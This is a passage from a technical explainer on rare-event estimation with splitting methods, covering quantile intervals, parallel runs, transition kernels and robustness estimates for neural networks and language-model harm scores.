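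The variance formula is of limited use in practice because the evaluator doesn't know f(q). Guyader and colleagues found a confidence interval that does without it. The number of levels below q has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), so 95% of the time it is within about 1.96√m of m. Whenever it is, q lies between the levels numbered

m₋ = m − 1.96√m, rounded down, and m₊ = m + 1.96√m, rounded up.

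The evaluator only has to look up the scores of these two levels. In the running example they are levels 19,069 and 19,615, whose scores average 13.62 and 14.01. Reaching the upper one takes 273 moves beyond m, or about 5,500 extra model calls (1.4% of the run). Walter's R implementation makes the interval optional because it lengthens the run slightly.

Since the interval depends only on ranks, it remains valid if the judge's scores are rescaled by any increasing function. An interval of the form q̂ ± 1.96 standard errors lacks this property and also requires an estimate of the density. Dong and Nakayama describe how to estimate the density from the distance between two nearby quantiles, but it is difficult to choose how close the quantiles should be. Direct sampling also has an interval based on ranks, which uses the binomial distribution. Dong and Nakayama point out that this interval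 is not valid for most other sampling methods, because their counts are not binomial. Splitting can still use an interval based on ranks because the distribution of its count is also known, at least under the ideal conditions.

Another way to avoid the density is to compute a separate quantile from each of several small samples and use their spread. Dong and Nakayama tested this with direct sampling on a model of a project's completion time. With 400 samples in total, nominal 90% intervals for the 95th percentile contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 93% for the ranked interval. The quantile estimates from the small samples were biased, and averaging them did not remove the bias. Averaging quantiles from many small splitting runs, instead of merging their levels into one ranked list, could cause the same problem for an evaluator.

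### Heavy and flat tails

The table shows results for the same run, with 1,400 particles and p = 10^-6, on three scores with different tails. The probability estimate has a relative error of 10% in every case.

| Tail of the harm score | True q | p/f(q) | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 4.75 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 4.71 to 4.79 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 13.82 | 1 | 0.10 | 13.62 to 14.01 |
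| Power law, P(g(X) > s) = s^(−2) | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 907 to 1,103 |

The error in the quantile depends on the ratio of the density f(q) to p. In the exponential case f(q) is only 10^-6, but p is equally small, so the low density does not by itself make the quantile uncertain. The quantile becomes uncertain when the density is low relative to p, because the exceedance curve is then nearly flat and a wide range of scores have almost the same exceedance probability.

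Suppose ordinary responses have exponentially distributed scores, but one response in a million belongs to a separate group of catastrophic failures with scores around 30 and a standard deviation of 1. Almost no scores fall between 20 and 27. Any threshold in that range has an exceedance probability very close to 10^-6, and a run can estimate that probability to within 10% if its moves can cross the gap. However, the quantile for p = 10^-6 could be almost anywhere in the gap, and the ranked interval typically runs from 15.4 to 29.1. An evaluator who reports only a point estimate may therefore give a score typical of ordinary responses after one run and a score typical of catastrophic failures after the next.

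Nakayama and Tuffin (2024), in *Some Asymptotic Regimes for Quantile Estimation*, work through a similar case for direct sampling. In their example, 70% of scores cluster around 0 and 30% around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The score that 30% of samples exceed is about 5, in the empty region between the clusters. They ask how many samples it takes to show that this quantile is below 10, with 95% confidence and a 95% chance of success. The usual formula, based on the density at the quantile, gives 41 billion. But the quantile is below 10 if fewer than 30% of scores are above 10. The true share is 15%, and showing that it is below 30% takes 61 samples.

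The figure of 41 billion comes from a symmetric interval whose width depends on the density. The upper limit of a ranked interval is below 10 exactly when enough samples score below 10, so the test only requires counting. By the normal approximation, about 80 samples are enough. The ranked interval is therefore much safer for a score that may have gaps.

### The watermark-detection test

The watermarking problem from the previous section, with its 20 Gaussian variables, also has a known quantile, which is 0.95 when p is 4.7 × 10^-11. Guyader and colleagues repeated their test with the single-level estimator, and the spread of the estimates closely matched the variance formula.

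Walter tested the averaged estimator with T = 20 and 100 repetitions, dividing 1,000 particles among different numbers of processors. The estimates were almost the same whenever each processor had at least ten particles. Walter used a two-pass parallel version that sets the length of its first pass to allow a 5% risk of ending with too few moves. In the configurations for which Walter gives counts, between one and five of the 100 runs fell short, which fits that risk. The test also showed that errors in the probability and the quantile are linked. If poorly mixed particles rise too fast, the run needs too few moves to reach a given score, so it overestimates both.

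With 1,000 particles, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0008 for this quantile, which is less than 0.1% of its value, while the relative error of the probability is 15%. The quantile's relative error is much smaller because the score in this test, an absolute cosine, cannot exceed 1 and has a tail that drops steeply near that limit. At 0.95, raising the threshold by 0.005 reduces the exceedance probability by a factor of about e. The test is good evidence that the formulas are correct, but the quantile error would not be this small for a harm score with a heavy tail.

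### Quantiles of a bounded judge score

Many judges give scores between 0 and 1, and their quantiles can be misleadingly precise in the same way. Suppose a judge converts the exponential score s of the running example to s/(1 + s). The quantile for p = 10^-6 is then 0.932, with a typical interval of 0.932 to 0.933. For p = 10^-5 it is 0.920, and for p = 10^-7 it is 0.942. A hundredfold change in probability therefore moves the quantile by only about 0.02. If an update raises a model's quantile from 0.932 to 0.942, a decision-maker may dismiss the change as small, although the updated model could exceed the old threshold ten times as often.

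A quantile of 0.932 means that one sample in a million scores higher than this with this judge and reference distribution. How harmful such a sample is depends on what the judge's scores mean. The particles left at the end of a splitting run are samples from roughly the worst millionth of the model's behaviour, so reviewers can read some of them and describe the harm in words. The average score of these particles also estimates how far the tail extends beyond q, which the quantile alone doesn't show. In the running example, this average is about 14.8. For a bounded score, it may be hardly higher than q, even if some of the responses are far more dangerous than others.

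A judge may also give its maximum score to more than one response in a million. The quantile then equals that maximum and does not change if such responses become more common. Walter (2015) points out in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* that ties also violate the continuity assumption behind the estimator, so the estimator is no longer consistent.

### Choosing between a quantile and a probability

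The quantile is the natural result to report when the rate is fixed and the threshold is adjustable, as with a monitor whose alarms people have to review. When the threshold has a meaning of its own, the exceedance probability is usually better. In an example Nakayama and Tuffin give from nuclear safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers whether the metal casing of the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in a postulated accident with a probability above 95%, and it requires 95% confidence in the answer. The limit is fixed, so the quantity to estimate is the probability that the temperature exceeds it. An AI developer is in the same position if experts have established the score at which a response amounts to usable help with a weapon.

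Probabilities are also easier to use in further calculations. If half of all queries come from a group with a rate of 2 × 10^-6 and the other half from a group with a rate of zero, the overall rate is 10^-6. The quantiles of two groups cannot be averaged this way.

The quantile is more stable than the probability of exceeding a threshold when many samples have nearly the same score. In a second example from Nakayama and Tuffin, half of all scores lie in a narrow spike around 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A quantile inside the spike can be estimated very precisely because the density there is about 200, but the probability of exceeding a threshold inside the spike changes greatly if the threshold moves by a few thousandths. A judge that gives very similar scores to a large group of borderline responses creates the same problem, and a small recalibration of the judge could then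 change the reported harm rate severalfold.

A single run can estimate both the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold and the quantile at a fixed rate. The formula (1 − 1/N)^M estimates the probability of exceeding any score that the run has passed, where M is the number of levels up to that score. In the running example, about 16,800 levels lie below a score of 12, which gives a probability of 6 × 10^-6. The evaluator can plot this probability against the score, up to the last level, and mark the fixed threshold and the fixed rate on the curve. A long flat stretch near the fixed rate suggests that the quantile is poorly determined, and a steep drop near the threshold suggests that the probability depends on the judge's exact calibration.

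## Dividing the work among parallel processors

Removing only the lowest particle gives the smallest variance, but it seems to limit the evaluator to a single processor. Each new level is the lowest score in the whole population, which isn't known until the previous move is complete. In the running example, about 19,340 moves of 20 kernel steps each would have to run one after another, which would take 45 days at ten seconds per model call. Walter objects for this reason that the algorithm of Guyader and colleagues can take longer on a computer with many processors than methods that need more calls.

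### Pooling independent runs

The solution is to follow each particle separately. If a particle repeatedly moves to a random point above its own last score, the memoryless property makes its successive converted scores a Poisson process of rate 1. The lowest-particle algorithm moves each of its N particles this way, because the current level is always the score of the particle about to move. Under the ideal conditions, the other particles therefore affect only the order of the moves, which does not change the result. The N independent processes of rate 1 merge into a single process of rate N.

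Suppose that K processors each run the algorithm on their own n = N/K particles, without any communication, until all the particles are above q. Processor k makes Mₖ moves, a Poisson variable with mean n ln(1/p). Independent Poisson variables add up to a Poisson variable, so the total has mean N ln(1/p), exactly as in one run with N particles. The estimate is

p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^(M₁ + M₂ + … + M_K),

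with the same variance and confidence interval as a single run.

The evaluator has to add up the moves from all processors before calculating the estimate. Averaging the processors' separate estimates, (1 − 1/n)^(Mₖ), is also unbiased but less precise. In the running example, with 14 particles on each of 100 processors, averaging raises the coefficient of variation from 10% to 13%, as much as discarding about 40% of the particles would. With one particle per processor, averaging is no better than direct sampling, because (1 − 1/1)^M is zero unless the particle's first score is above q.

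Each run also needs a stopping rule that does not depend on the other runs, such as a fixed threshold q. Nested sampling, a related method, estimates an average by removing the worst points one by one. Walter (2014), in *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation*, points out that its usual stopping rules depend on all the runs. Users often stop when the latest contribution is a small fraction of the current estimate, and checking this requires merging the results of all runs after every move. An evaluator who wants the average harm score would face the same problem. Walter solves it by drawing the total number of moves at random before the start, which keeps the estimate unbiased and at most roughly doubles its variance.

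### The wait for the slowest run

The result is complete only when the last processor finishes. The number of moves on one processor has mean λ = n ln(1/p) and standard deviation √λ, and it is approximately normal. A standard normal variable exceeds z with a probability that falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/K gives z = √(2 ln K), so the slowest of K processors makes about √λ × √(2 ln K) more moves than average. Including the n initial calls, Walter's formula for the expected running time, in sequential calls, is

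t ≈ n + T × (λ + √λ × √(2 ln K)).

For a given coefficient of variation δ, N is ln(1/p)/δ², so λ = (ln p)²/(Kδ²). The relative delay is √(2 ln K/λ).

In the running example, a processor makes 193 moves on average, or about 3,870 sequential calls. The standard deviation is 13.9 moves and √(2 ln 100) is 3.03, so the formula gives 22% more moves than average for the slowest processor. The formula slightly overstates the delay, because the largest of 100 standard normal variables averages only 2.51. A direct calculation gives about 229 moves for the slowest processor, or 4,600 calls, which is 18% above the average. At ten seconds per call, the run takes 13 hours. Direct sampling with the same error needs about a million calls on each processor, which would take 117 days.

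Walter states that the delay multiplies the running time by about 1.1 at standard values (ln(1/p) = 10, K = 100 and an error of 10%), but the formula gives 1.3 for these values. The delay is much smaller when each processor has more particles. With ten processors and 140 particles on each, the slowest takes 3.5% longer than the average.

Waiting lengthens the run but adds no model calls, so it costs nothing extra if the evaluator pays per call. Stopping the slowest runs early and leaving them out biases the estimate, since those runs are slow because they needed many moves. Dropping the slowest ten of the 100 runs would raise the estimate by about 21%.

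### Batches and fixed fractions

Processors can also work on one shared population if the evaluator replaces the b lowest particles in parallel at each step. With b = K, each processor makes one move per step. Physicists use the same scheme in nested sampling. *Superposition Enhanced Nested Sampling* (2014) removes one point per processor at each step and keeps the scores of all the removed points for later analysis.

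Keeping a fixed fraction p₀ at each level is the same procedure with b = N(1 − p₀). If a run needs ℓ rounds of new particles, its time in sequential calls is

t ≈ N/K + T × ℓ × N(1 − p₀)/K, with the last fraction rounded up to a whole number.

A small p₀ needs few rounds but more particles for the same precision. A p₀ so close to 1 that b is smaller than K leaves processors idle. Walter finds that the fastest choice lies between these extremes, at N(1 − p₀) = K, which gives each processor one move per batch.

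The table compares the schemes on 100 processors for p = 10^-6, T = 20 and an error of about 10%, assuming that every call takes the same time and that communication takes no time.

| Scheme | Particles or samples | Rounds | Sequential calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, 14 particles each | 1,400 | 1 | 4,600 |
| Batches of 100 | 1,400 | 186 | 3,730 |
| Fixed fraction of 3/4 | 1,600 | 48 | 3,860 |
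| Fixed fraction of 1/10 | 5,470 | 5 or 6 | 5,100 to 6,100 |
| One population, one move at a time | 1,400 | 19,340 | 387,000 |
| Direct sampling | 101 million | 1 | 1,010,000 |

Walter concludes that independent runs are always faster than the best fixed fraction, but that comparison leaves out the wait for the slowest run. With the wait included, batches of 100 are about 19% faster than independent runs, because every processor makes the same number of moves and none has to wait for a run that needed more. Bréhier and colleagues calculate that using K processors on one population divides the computing time by K, just as sharing out independent repetitions does. Their calculation includes generating and sorting the particles, but not the time that processors spend waiting.

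Batches lose their advantage when calls differ in length, because each step then lasts as long as its slowest chain of 20 calls. If call times vary independently with a standard deviation of about 40% of their mean, the two schemes take equally long. If call times are instead independent and exponentially distributed, batches take as long as about 6,100 average calls, while independent runs still take about 4,600. Independent runs are less affected because long and short calls largely cancel out over the thousands that each processor makes.

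With a very large number of processors, keeping a fixed fraction of the particles at each level is the fastest method. Independent runs would not finish much sooner with 1,000 processors, because each run needs about ten particles to work reliably. They would take about 3,600 sequential calls and reach an error of 3.7%, which may be more precision than the evaluator needs. A single population of 2,000 particles that keeps half at each level reaches an error of 10% in about 380 sequential calls.

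Subset simulation can shorten the sequence of calls further by keeping every state of its Markov chains. Eshra and colleagues use 1,000 particles and keep a tenth at each level, so 100 chains each make nine sequential calls per level. On 100 processors, a run down to a probability of 10^-6 would take about 55 sequential calls. The estimate's error would be at least 23%, and larger once the correlation between states is included. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 300 calls per processor if the states were independent, and several times as many if they are strongly correlated.

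### How few particles a run can have

A run can in theory consist of a single particle, but new particles start as copies of others, so a very small run has few starting points, most of them closely related. To reduce this problem, Walter avoids starting a move from copies that descend from the particle being replaced. If no other starting point is left, the program uses one of these copies and counts the move only if the kernel accepts at least one change. Moves without an accepted change still use 20 calls each.

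To test how small a run can be, Walter divided 1,000 particles in eight ways, from a single run of 1,000 particles to 1,000 runs of one particle each, and repeated each division 100 times. The test problems were the watermark detector and a vibrating mechanical system with eight random inputs, whose failure probability ranged from about 5 × 10^-3 to 4 × 10^-7 depending on the strength of a spring. With ten or more particles per run, the estimates barely depended on how the particles were divided. Running times matched the formula except for the watermark detector with one or two particles per run. The resulting advice is to use at least ten particles per run, which allows up to 140 processors in the running example.

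Harm scores over prompts may need larger runs than the two test problems, which have smooth scores and Gaussian inputs. Suppose only prompts in one language can lead to the harmful event, these prompts make up 5% of the reference distribution, and the kernel cannot change a prompt's language. A run with 14 particles then has a 49% chance (0.95^14) of starting without any of them. Such a run can never reach the threshold, so it never finishes, and leaving it out would bias the estimate. With 140 particles, the chance is 0.08%. A single population of 1,400 starts with about 70 of these prompts and copies them as the others drop out. This is a good reason to prefer batches, or fewer and larger independent runs, when the kernel explores poorly.

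### Quantiles from several runs

To estimate a quantile, the evaluator needs level number m = N ln(1/p) of the merged process, or 19,342 in the running example. Each run records only its own levels, so the merged list is complete only up to the highest score that every run has passed. If 99 runs have reached a score of 14 and one has reached 11, some levels between 11 and 14 are still missing. Walter gives two algorithms that ensure the list is complete.

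The two-pass algorithm works as follows:

1. Each run makes a fixed number of moves, m₀.
2. The evaluator finds the highest level that any run has reached.
3. Each run continues until all its particles are above that level.
4. The evaluator merges and sorts the levels and averages numbers m − 1 and m.

If m₀ is n ln(1/p) rounded up, which is 194 in the running example, the merged list is certain to be long enough. The slowest run then makes roughly 270 moves, or 5,400 calls. Accepting a 5% risk that the list is too short reduces m₀ to 168 and the slowest run to about 240 moves, or 4,800 calls. If the list is too short, the runs can continue from where they stopped. With either value of m₀, the list usually extends far enough to include the upper limit of the ranked confidence interval.

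In the synchronised algorithm, every run makes one move per round. After each round, the evaluator finds the lowest of the runs' current levels, counts the recorded levels up to that score, and stops when there are at least m. This takes about 230 rounds, or 4,600 sequential calls, with no risk of a short list. But the processors must exchange scores after every move, and Walter warns that this may slow the algorithm down. Runs that have already passed the quantile also keep moving, so the synchronised algorithm makes about 460,000 calls in total, compared with about 400,000 for the two-pass algorithm with m₀ = 168. When calls differ in length, the two-pass algorithm is also likely to finish sooner, because its runs wait for one another only twice.

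Whatever the algorithm, the evaluator should save every level of every run. Together, these levels make up only about 20,000 numbers, and Walter's corrections for tied scores require them to be merged and sorted.

### Running the method on language models

For a language model, a "processor" is a stream of requests run one after another. One GPU can handle many streams through batched inference, which generates the next token of many responses at the same time. Up to a point, this takes little longer than generating a single response, so 100 streams may need only one server.

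Batching helps direct sampling even more, because all its samples can run at once. With about 22,000 streams, direct sampling would finish the running example as quickly as splitting does with 100, but it would still make 260 times as many calls.

Responses of unequal length can waste much of a server's capacity. If a server waits for all 100 responses in a batch to finish before starting the next batch, and response lengths are exponentially distributed, a batch takes on average 5.2 times as long as a single response. Server software can avoid this loss by starting a new response as soon as one ends, but only if the runs are independent or other work is available.

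Response lengths can also change during a run. Eshra and colleagues used response length as the score, and for the model GPT-OSS-20B the median rose from 323 tokens in the initial sample to 3,240 among the newly accepted prompts at the next level. A quarter of the responses to those new prompts had more than 11,000 tokens. An evaluator who budgets by calls could badly underestimate the time and cost, and should count tokens instead.

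Some parallel versions of nested sampling eliminate waiting. *Nested Sampling for Exploring Lennard-Jones Clusters* (2025) describes a program in which one process replaces the worst points while all the others continuously search for new ones. With a language model, this design could bias the population toward short responses, because they finish first. Inserting new particles in the order their moves began, rather than the order they finished, would prevent this.

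The judge adds delay because every kernel step needs a harm score before the next step can begin. A judge that takes five seconds lengthens a ten-second step by half, whereas a fixed rule such as a token count adds almost no time. If there are more runs than the model can serve at once, the model can respond to some while the judge scores others. This keeps both in use, although each run still waits for its scores.

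Companies that sell access to their models usually limit requests and tokens per minute. At 1,000 requests per minute, the 388,000 model calls of the running example take at least 6.5 hours, however many streams the evaluator opens. If each call takes ten seconds, 167 streams are enough to reach that limit. If the judge's calls count toward the same limit, the minimum time doubles. Cost can be a tighter constraint than time, and it led Eshra and colleagues to stop their runs on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after at most four levels.

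The burn-in is the hardest part to speed up because each of a particle's 20 kernel steps starts from the result of the step before. Extra hardware can still help when the kernel rejects many changes, because a rejected change leaves the particle where it was. The evaluator can try four changes to the same particle in parallel, check them in a fixed order, keep the first accepted one, and discard any after it. At the 30% acceptance rate that Eshra and colleagues aim for, this completes 2.5 steps on average in the time one step takes. It uses about 1.6 times as many calls as running the steps one at a time, but doesn't change the distribution of the result.

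Methods that split unfinished responses to a fixed prompt need no burn-in. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) extend all partial responses independently and regroup them at checkpoints. With enough streams, a whole run takes little longer than generating one long response, plus a pause at each checkpoint.

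## Choosing the random move that generates new particles

The formulas so far are accurate only if the transition kernel turns each copied particle into a nearly independent draw from the reference distribution above the current level.

### Conditions for a valid kernel

A kernel is valid if it leaves unchanged the reference distribution restricted to scores above the current level. A particle that follows this distribution before the step then still follows it afterwards. To guarantee this, the evaluator needs a reference density f(x) known up to a constant factor and a reversible rule for proposing changes, and must reject every change that takes the score to the current level or below.

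Let K(x, x′) be the probability density of a step from x to x′. The rule is reversible if

f(x) K(x, x′) = f(x′) K(x′, x) for every pair of points.

In a large population distributed according to f, as many particles then step from x to x′ as from x′ to x, so the distribution stays the same. Rejecting steps that would take a particle below the level preserves this balance, because the particle stays where it is and steps between points above the level are unaffected.

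The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm makes almost any random change reversible. It proposes a new point x* with density k(x, x*) and accepts it with probability

min(1, f(x*) k(x*, x) / (f(x) k(x, x*))),

provided that g(x*) is above the level. Because only the ratio of the two densities matters, any constant factor in f cancels. The evaluator has to know how much more probable one sample is than another, but not how probable either of them is. If the proposal is symmetric, k cancels as well.

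Standard Gaussian inputs allow a more direct rule, which Walter used with σ = 0.3:

x* = (x + σW)/√(1 + σ²), where W is a fresh standard Gaussian vector.

Adding σW raises the variance of each coordinate to 1 + σ², and the division brings it back to 1. The rule is already reversible, so the evaluator only has to check the score.

For example, take two independent standard Gaussian inputs, a harm score of x₁ + x₂ and a current level of 2. The copied particle is at (1.5, 1.0) and scores 2.5. With σ = 0.3 and W = (0.8, −0.5), Metropolis–Hastings proposes x + σW = (1.74, 0.85), which scores 2.59. The density there is e^(−(1.74² + 0.85² − 1.5² − 1.0²)/2) = 0.78 times the density at the old point, so the algorithm accepts the move with probability 0.78. The direct rule divides the same proposed point by 1.044 and moves the particle to (1.67, 0.81). The score falls slightly, to 2.48, but the rule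 allows this because the score is still above 2. With W = (−1.2, −0.9), the two proposals score 1.87 and 1.79, both below 2, so both rules leave the particle in place.

If an evaluator accepted every symmetric proposal above the level without comparing densities, particles would drift towards improbable inputs. They would reach the threshold in too few moves, and the estimate of p would be too high.

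### Step size, acceptance rate and burn-in

A kernel that never changes anything is also valid but not useful, because the kernel has to move the copy far enough from its starting point within the burn-in. Small steps rarely fall below the level but cover little distance, while large steps are mostly rejected.

The table shows this trade-off for the direct rule. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the harm score is one of the coordinates, and the level is 4.75, which the score exceeds with probability 10^-6. The last column gives the correlation between the values, before and after a 20-step burn-in, of the coordinates that do not affect the score.

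| Step size σ | Accepted steps | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 94% | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 47% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.8 |

The best of these step sizes has an acceptance rate of about a quarter. At σ = 1, more than 40% of the copies never move. Even at σ = 0.5, a good deal of correlation remains after 20 steps, but this doesn't matter here because it is in coordinates that don't affect the score. The scores are spread over only about 0.2 above the level, so at σ = 0.3 they become nearly independent within 20 steps. This helps explain why T = 20 was enough in Walter's tests. A harm score that depends on many features of a sample may need a much longer burn-in.

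What matters is whether a copy's chance of reaching the threshold still depends on the particle it came from. The variance formula given by Cérou and Guyader includes this dependence. If the run keeps a fraction p₀ at each level, a level ideally adds (1 − p₀)/(Np₀) to the squared coefficient of variation. An imperfect kernel adds a further

(1/(Np₀)) × average of (h/h̄ − 1)²,

where h is the chance that a survivor's changed copy will eventually reach the threshold and h̄ is the average of h over the survivors.

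Suppose p₀ = 1/10 and only one survivor in ten produces copies that can reach the threshold. For this tenth, h is ten times the average, and for the rest it is zero. The average squared deviation is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9, so the level adds 9/N + 90/N = 99/N. A single level with p₀ = 1/100 would add the same amount. Copying the survivors therefore achieved nothing. The ideal formula gives only 9/N, so it understates the standard error from this level by a factor of 3.3. The confidence interval based on the number of moves has the same weakness.

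A longer burn-in reduces the dependence. Walter points out that the evaluator can offset the extra computation by using fewer particles, since the amount of computation depends on the product of N and T. Doubling T and halving N raises the stated error by 41%, but the stated error is then closer to the true one. Tit, Furon and Rousset prove in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021) that the distribution of the levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as T grows, if the kernel's density has a positive lower bound, meaning that each step has some minimum chance of reaching any part of the input space. The theorem does not specify how large T has to be for a particular network.

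### Image classifiers under random noise

Among neural networks, image classifiers under random noise meet these conditions best, because the evaluator chooses the reference distribution. For example, the evaluator might add independent noise of up to ±ε to every pixel of a given image. The density is then known exactly, and a kernel can change pixel values by small amounts.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to this problem. Their score is

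g(x) = max over i ≠ c of (zᵢ(x) − z_c(x)),

where zᵢ is the network's raw output for class i and c is the class it assigns to the clean image. The network misclassifies the noisy image when the score rises above zero. They kept a tenth of the particles at each level and changed all the particles with Metropolis–Hastings steps, including the survivors. Between levels they adjusted the step size to keep the acceptance rate near 23.4%, a standard target for random walks.

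They first tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any input can violate a given property, had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 steps per level, splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the others. Direct sampling with 10 billion samples missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for direct sampling.

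The time saved is partly due to the very large direct sample. At p = 10^-6, these settings require 50 to 60 million calls for an ideal error of about 7%. Direct sampling needs about 190 million calls for the same error, only three or four times as many. The long burn-in therefore removes most of the advantage at this probability, although it grows quickly for rarer events.

Webb and colleagues also found that keeping a larger fraction of the particles at each level introduced bias, especially for rarer events, unless they used more steps. In the ideal theory, by contrast, larger fractions are better. A larger fraction means more levels, each of which copies particles that may still be correlated from the level before. The lowest-particle algorithm keeps the largest possible fraction, so an evaluator who is unsure of the kernel has a reason to compare it with a run that keeps only a tenth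 of the particles.

On larger networks, the largest with about two million parameters, the estimates agreed with direct sampling wherever the event was common enough to check. For handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more steps. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked a network during training against noise and set every estimate below e^(−250), or about 10^-109, to that value. Direct sampling could not confirm probabilities that small, so these estimates depend entirely on the kernel.

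Tit and colleagues reduced the computation by about four orders of magnitude. They used the lowest-particle algorithm with only two particles and a burn-in of 20 to 40 steps, and tested only whether p was below a chosen limit. To use the direct Gaussian rule for uniform noise, they moved a Gaussian vector G and converted each coordinate to ε(2Φ(G) − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a limit of 10^-15, testing one ImageNet photograph took 1,000 to 1,600 network calls on average.

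A comparison with formal verification shows the risk of using only two particles. The test covered 225 combinations of a network and a safety property from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Splitting certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also nine that the verifier had not certified. Tit and colleagues count these nine as errors and say the limit of 10^-50 was not low enough. However, these networks have only five inputs, and a cube that fills 10^-50 of a five-dimensional box has sides 10^-10 times as long as the box's. Such a region would be too small for single-precision arithmetic to resolve. Unless the unsafe regions were extremely thin, it seems more likely that the two particles never found them. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, so repeating the test did not reveal the problem.

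### Gradients and simulated driving

Both groups suggested using the network's gradient, which shows how to change an input to raise the score fastest. Simply moving particles along the gradient is not valid, because it crowds them together and distorts their distribution. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, note that correcting for this distortion requires second derivatives, which usually take too much computation.

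This method replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. A particle with a score below q gets the weight e^(−β(q − g(x))), and the algorithm raises β in stages until most particles are above q. Unlike a hard level, this penalty has a slope that the kernel can follow. The kernel is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the particle as a ball rolling over a landscape and does not compress the population. At each stage, the method also trains a second neural network to map the particles to a nearly Gaussian cloud, where they are easier to move.

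Sinha and colleagues compared this method, neural bridge sampling, with direct sampling and ordinary splitting. Each method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs. The table gives the relative errors over ten trials, calculated as the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

| Simulated test | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
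|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional formula | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car on a hill | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing driver A | about 2.5 × 10^-5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | about 9.5 × 10^-6 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did well on the formula and the rocket landings, even though the wind gusts in the landings had 100 dimensions. In the hill test, a neural network drives an underpowered car up a slope. Formal verification had proved that the network succeeds from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest, but the network sometimes fails when the car starts with a small random velocity. The failures lie in a thin, sharply curved region with only two dimensions, where local moves mix so badly that splitting was less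 accurate than direct sampling. The shape of the failure region can therefore matter more than the number of dimensions.

The racing drivers are two learned systems that steer from images. Their average rewards were almost identical, 903 and 899, but driver A was about 2.6 times as likely to do extremely badly. This ratio is rough because the reference values for this test come from only two million direct runs, which contain about 50 failures for A and 19 for B.

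All these experiments are several years old, and their networks are tiny by the standards of 2026. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses gradients from back-propagation, which is also used to train the network. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) replaces splitting with sampling around failures found by adversarial attacks. This method gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it depends on the attack succeeding, and Tit and Furon acknowledge that it cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. When Eshra and colleagues applied subset simulation to language models in 2026, they also faced the problem that nobody has a formula for the density of user prompts.

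### Losing a route to the rare event

Local moves are most dangerous when the event can happen in several ways. Suppose p = 10^-6 and consider the intermediate level with an exceedance probability of 10^-2. One in 1,000 samples above this level contains encoded text, and the rest are ordinary prompts. An ordinary prompt above the level has a chance of about 10^-5 of exceeding the final threshold, while a prompt with encoded text has a 9% chance. The encoded prompts therefore account for 90% of the rare event. The kernel changes individual words, so it can't turn an ordinary prompt into an encoded one.

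If a run has 1,000 independent particles at this level, the chance that none of them contains encoded text is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The number that do has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the final estimate depends almost entirely on it:

| Encoded prompts at the level | Share of runs | Typical estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.9 × 10^-6 |
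| 3 or more | 8% | 2.8 × 10^-6 or more |

The average of these estimates is 10^-6, which is correct, but their coefficient of variation is about 90%, compared with the 12% given by the formula for ideal conditions. A run that misses the encoded prompts gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^-7, and you can't tell from its number of moves that the true probability is ten times higher. This is an example of the apparent bias that Bréhier and colleagues observed.

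A run is more likely to miss the encoded prompts when its particles are correlated copies. If the 1,000 particles are copies of only 100 independent survivors, 90% of runs miss these prompts.

Dividing the particles among many small runs can turn the problem into a bias that repeating the whole procedure does not correct. In the running example, each of 100 processors has 14 particles. On average, 1.4 runs include an encoded prompt at the intermediate level and give an estimate near 6 × 10^-5, while the others give about 10^-7. The best method under ideal conditions is to add up the moves, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the 100 estimates and here gives about 1.1 × 10^-7. The ordinary average of the separate estimates is still right in the long run and only slightly less precise under ideal conditions, so an evaluator who distrusts the kernel should calculate both and investigate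 any large difference.

More particles also help, but many are needed. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 4,600 particles in a single population, and reducing the total error to 10% takes about 82,000. With T = 20, using 82,000 particles requires 23 million model calls, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

If the evaluator knows what kind of jump is missing, using a better kernel takes less computation. Here, a step that occasionally encodes or decodes a prompt would connect the two groups, provided the acceptance rule accounts for how common each kind of prompt is. A step that draws a new sample from the reference distribution is also valid and can reach every route. But at a level with an exceedance probability of 10^-4, the kernel accepts only one such step in 10,000, so the method is hardly better than direct sampling.

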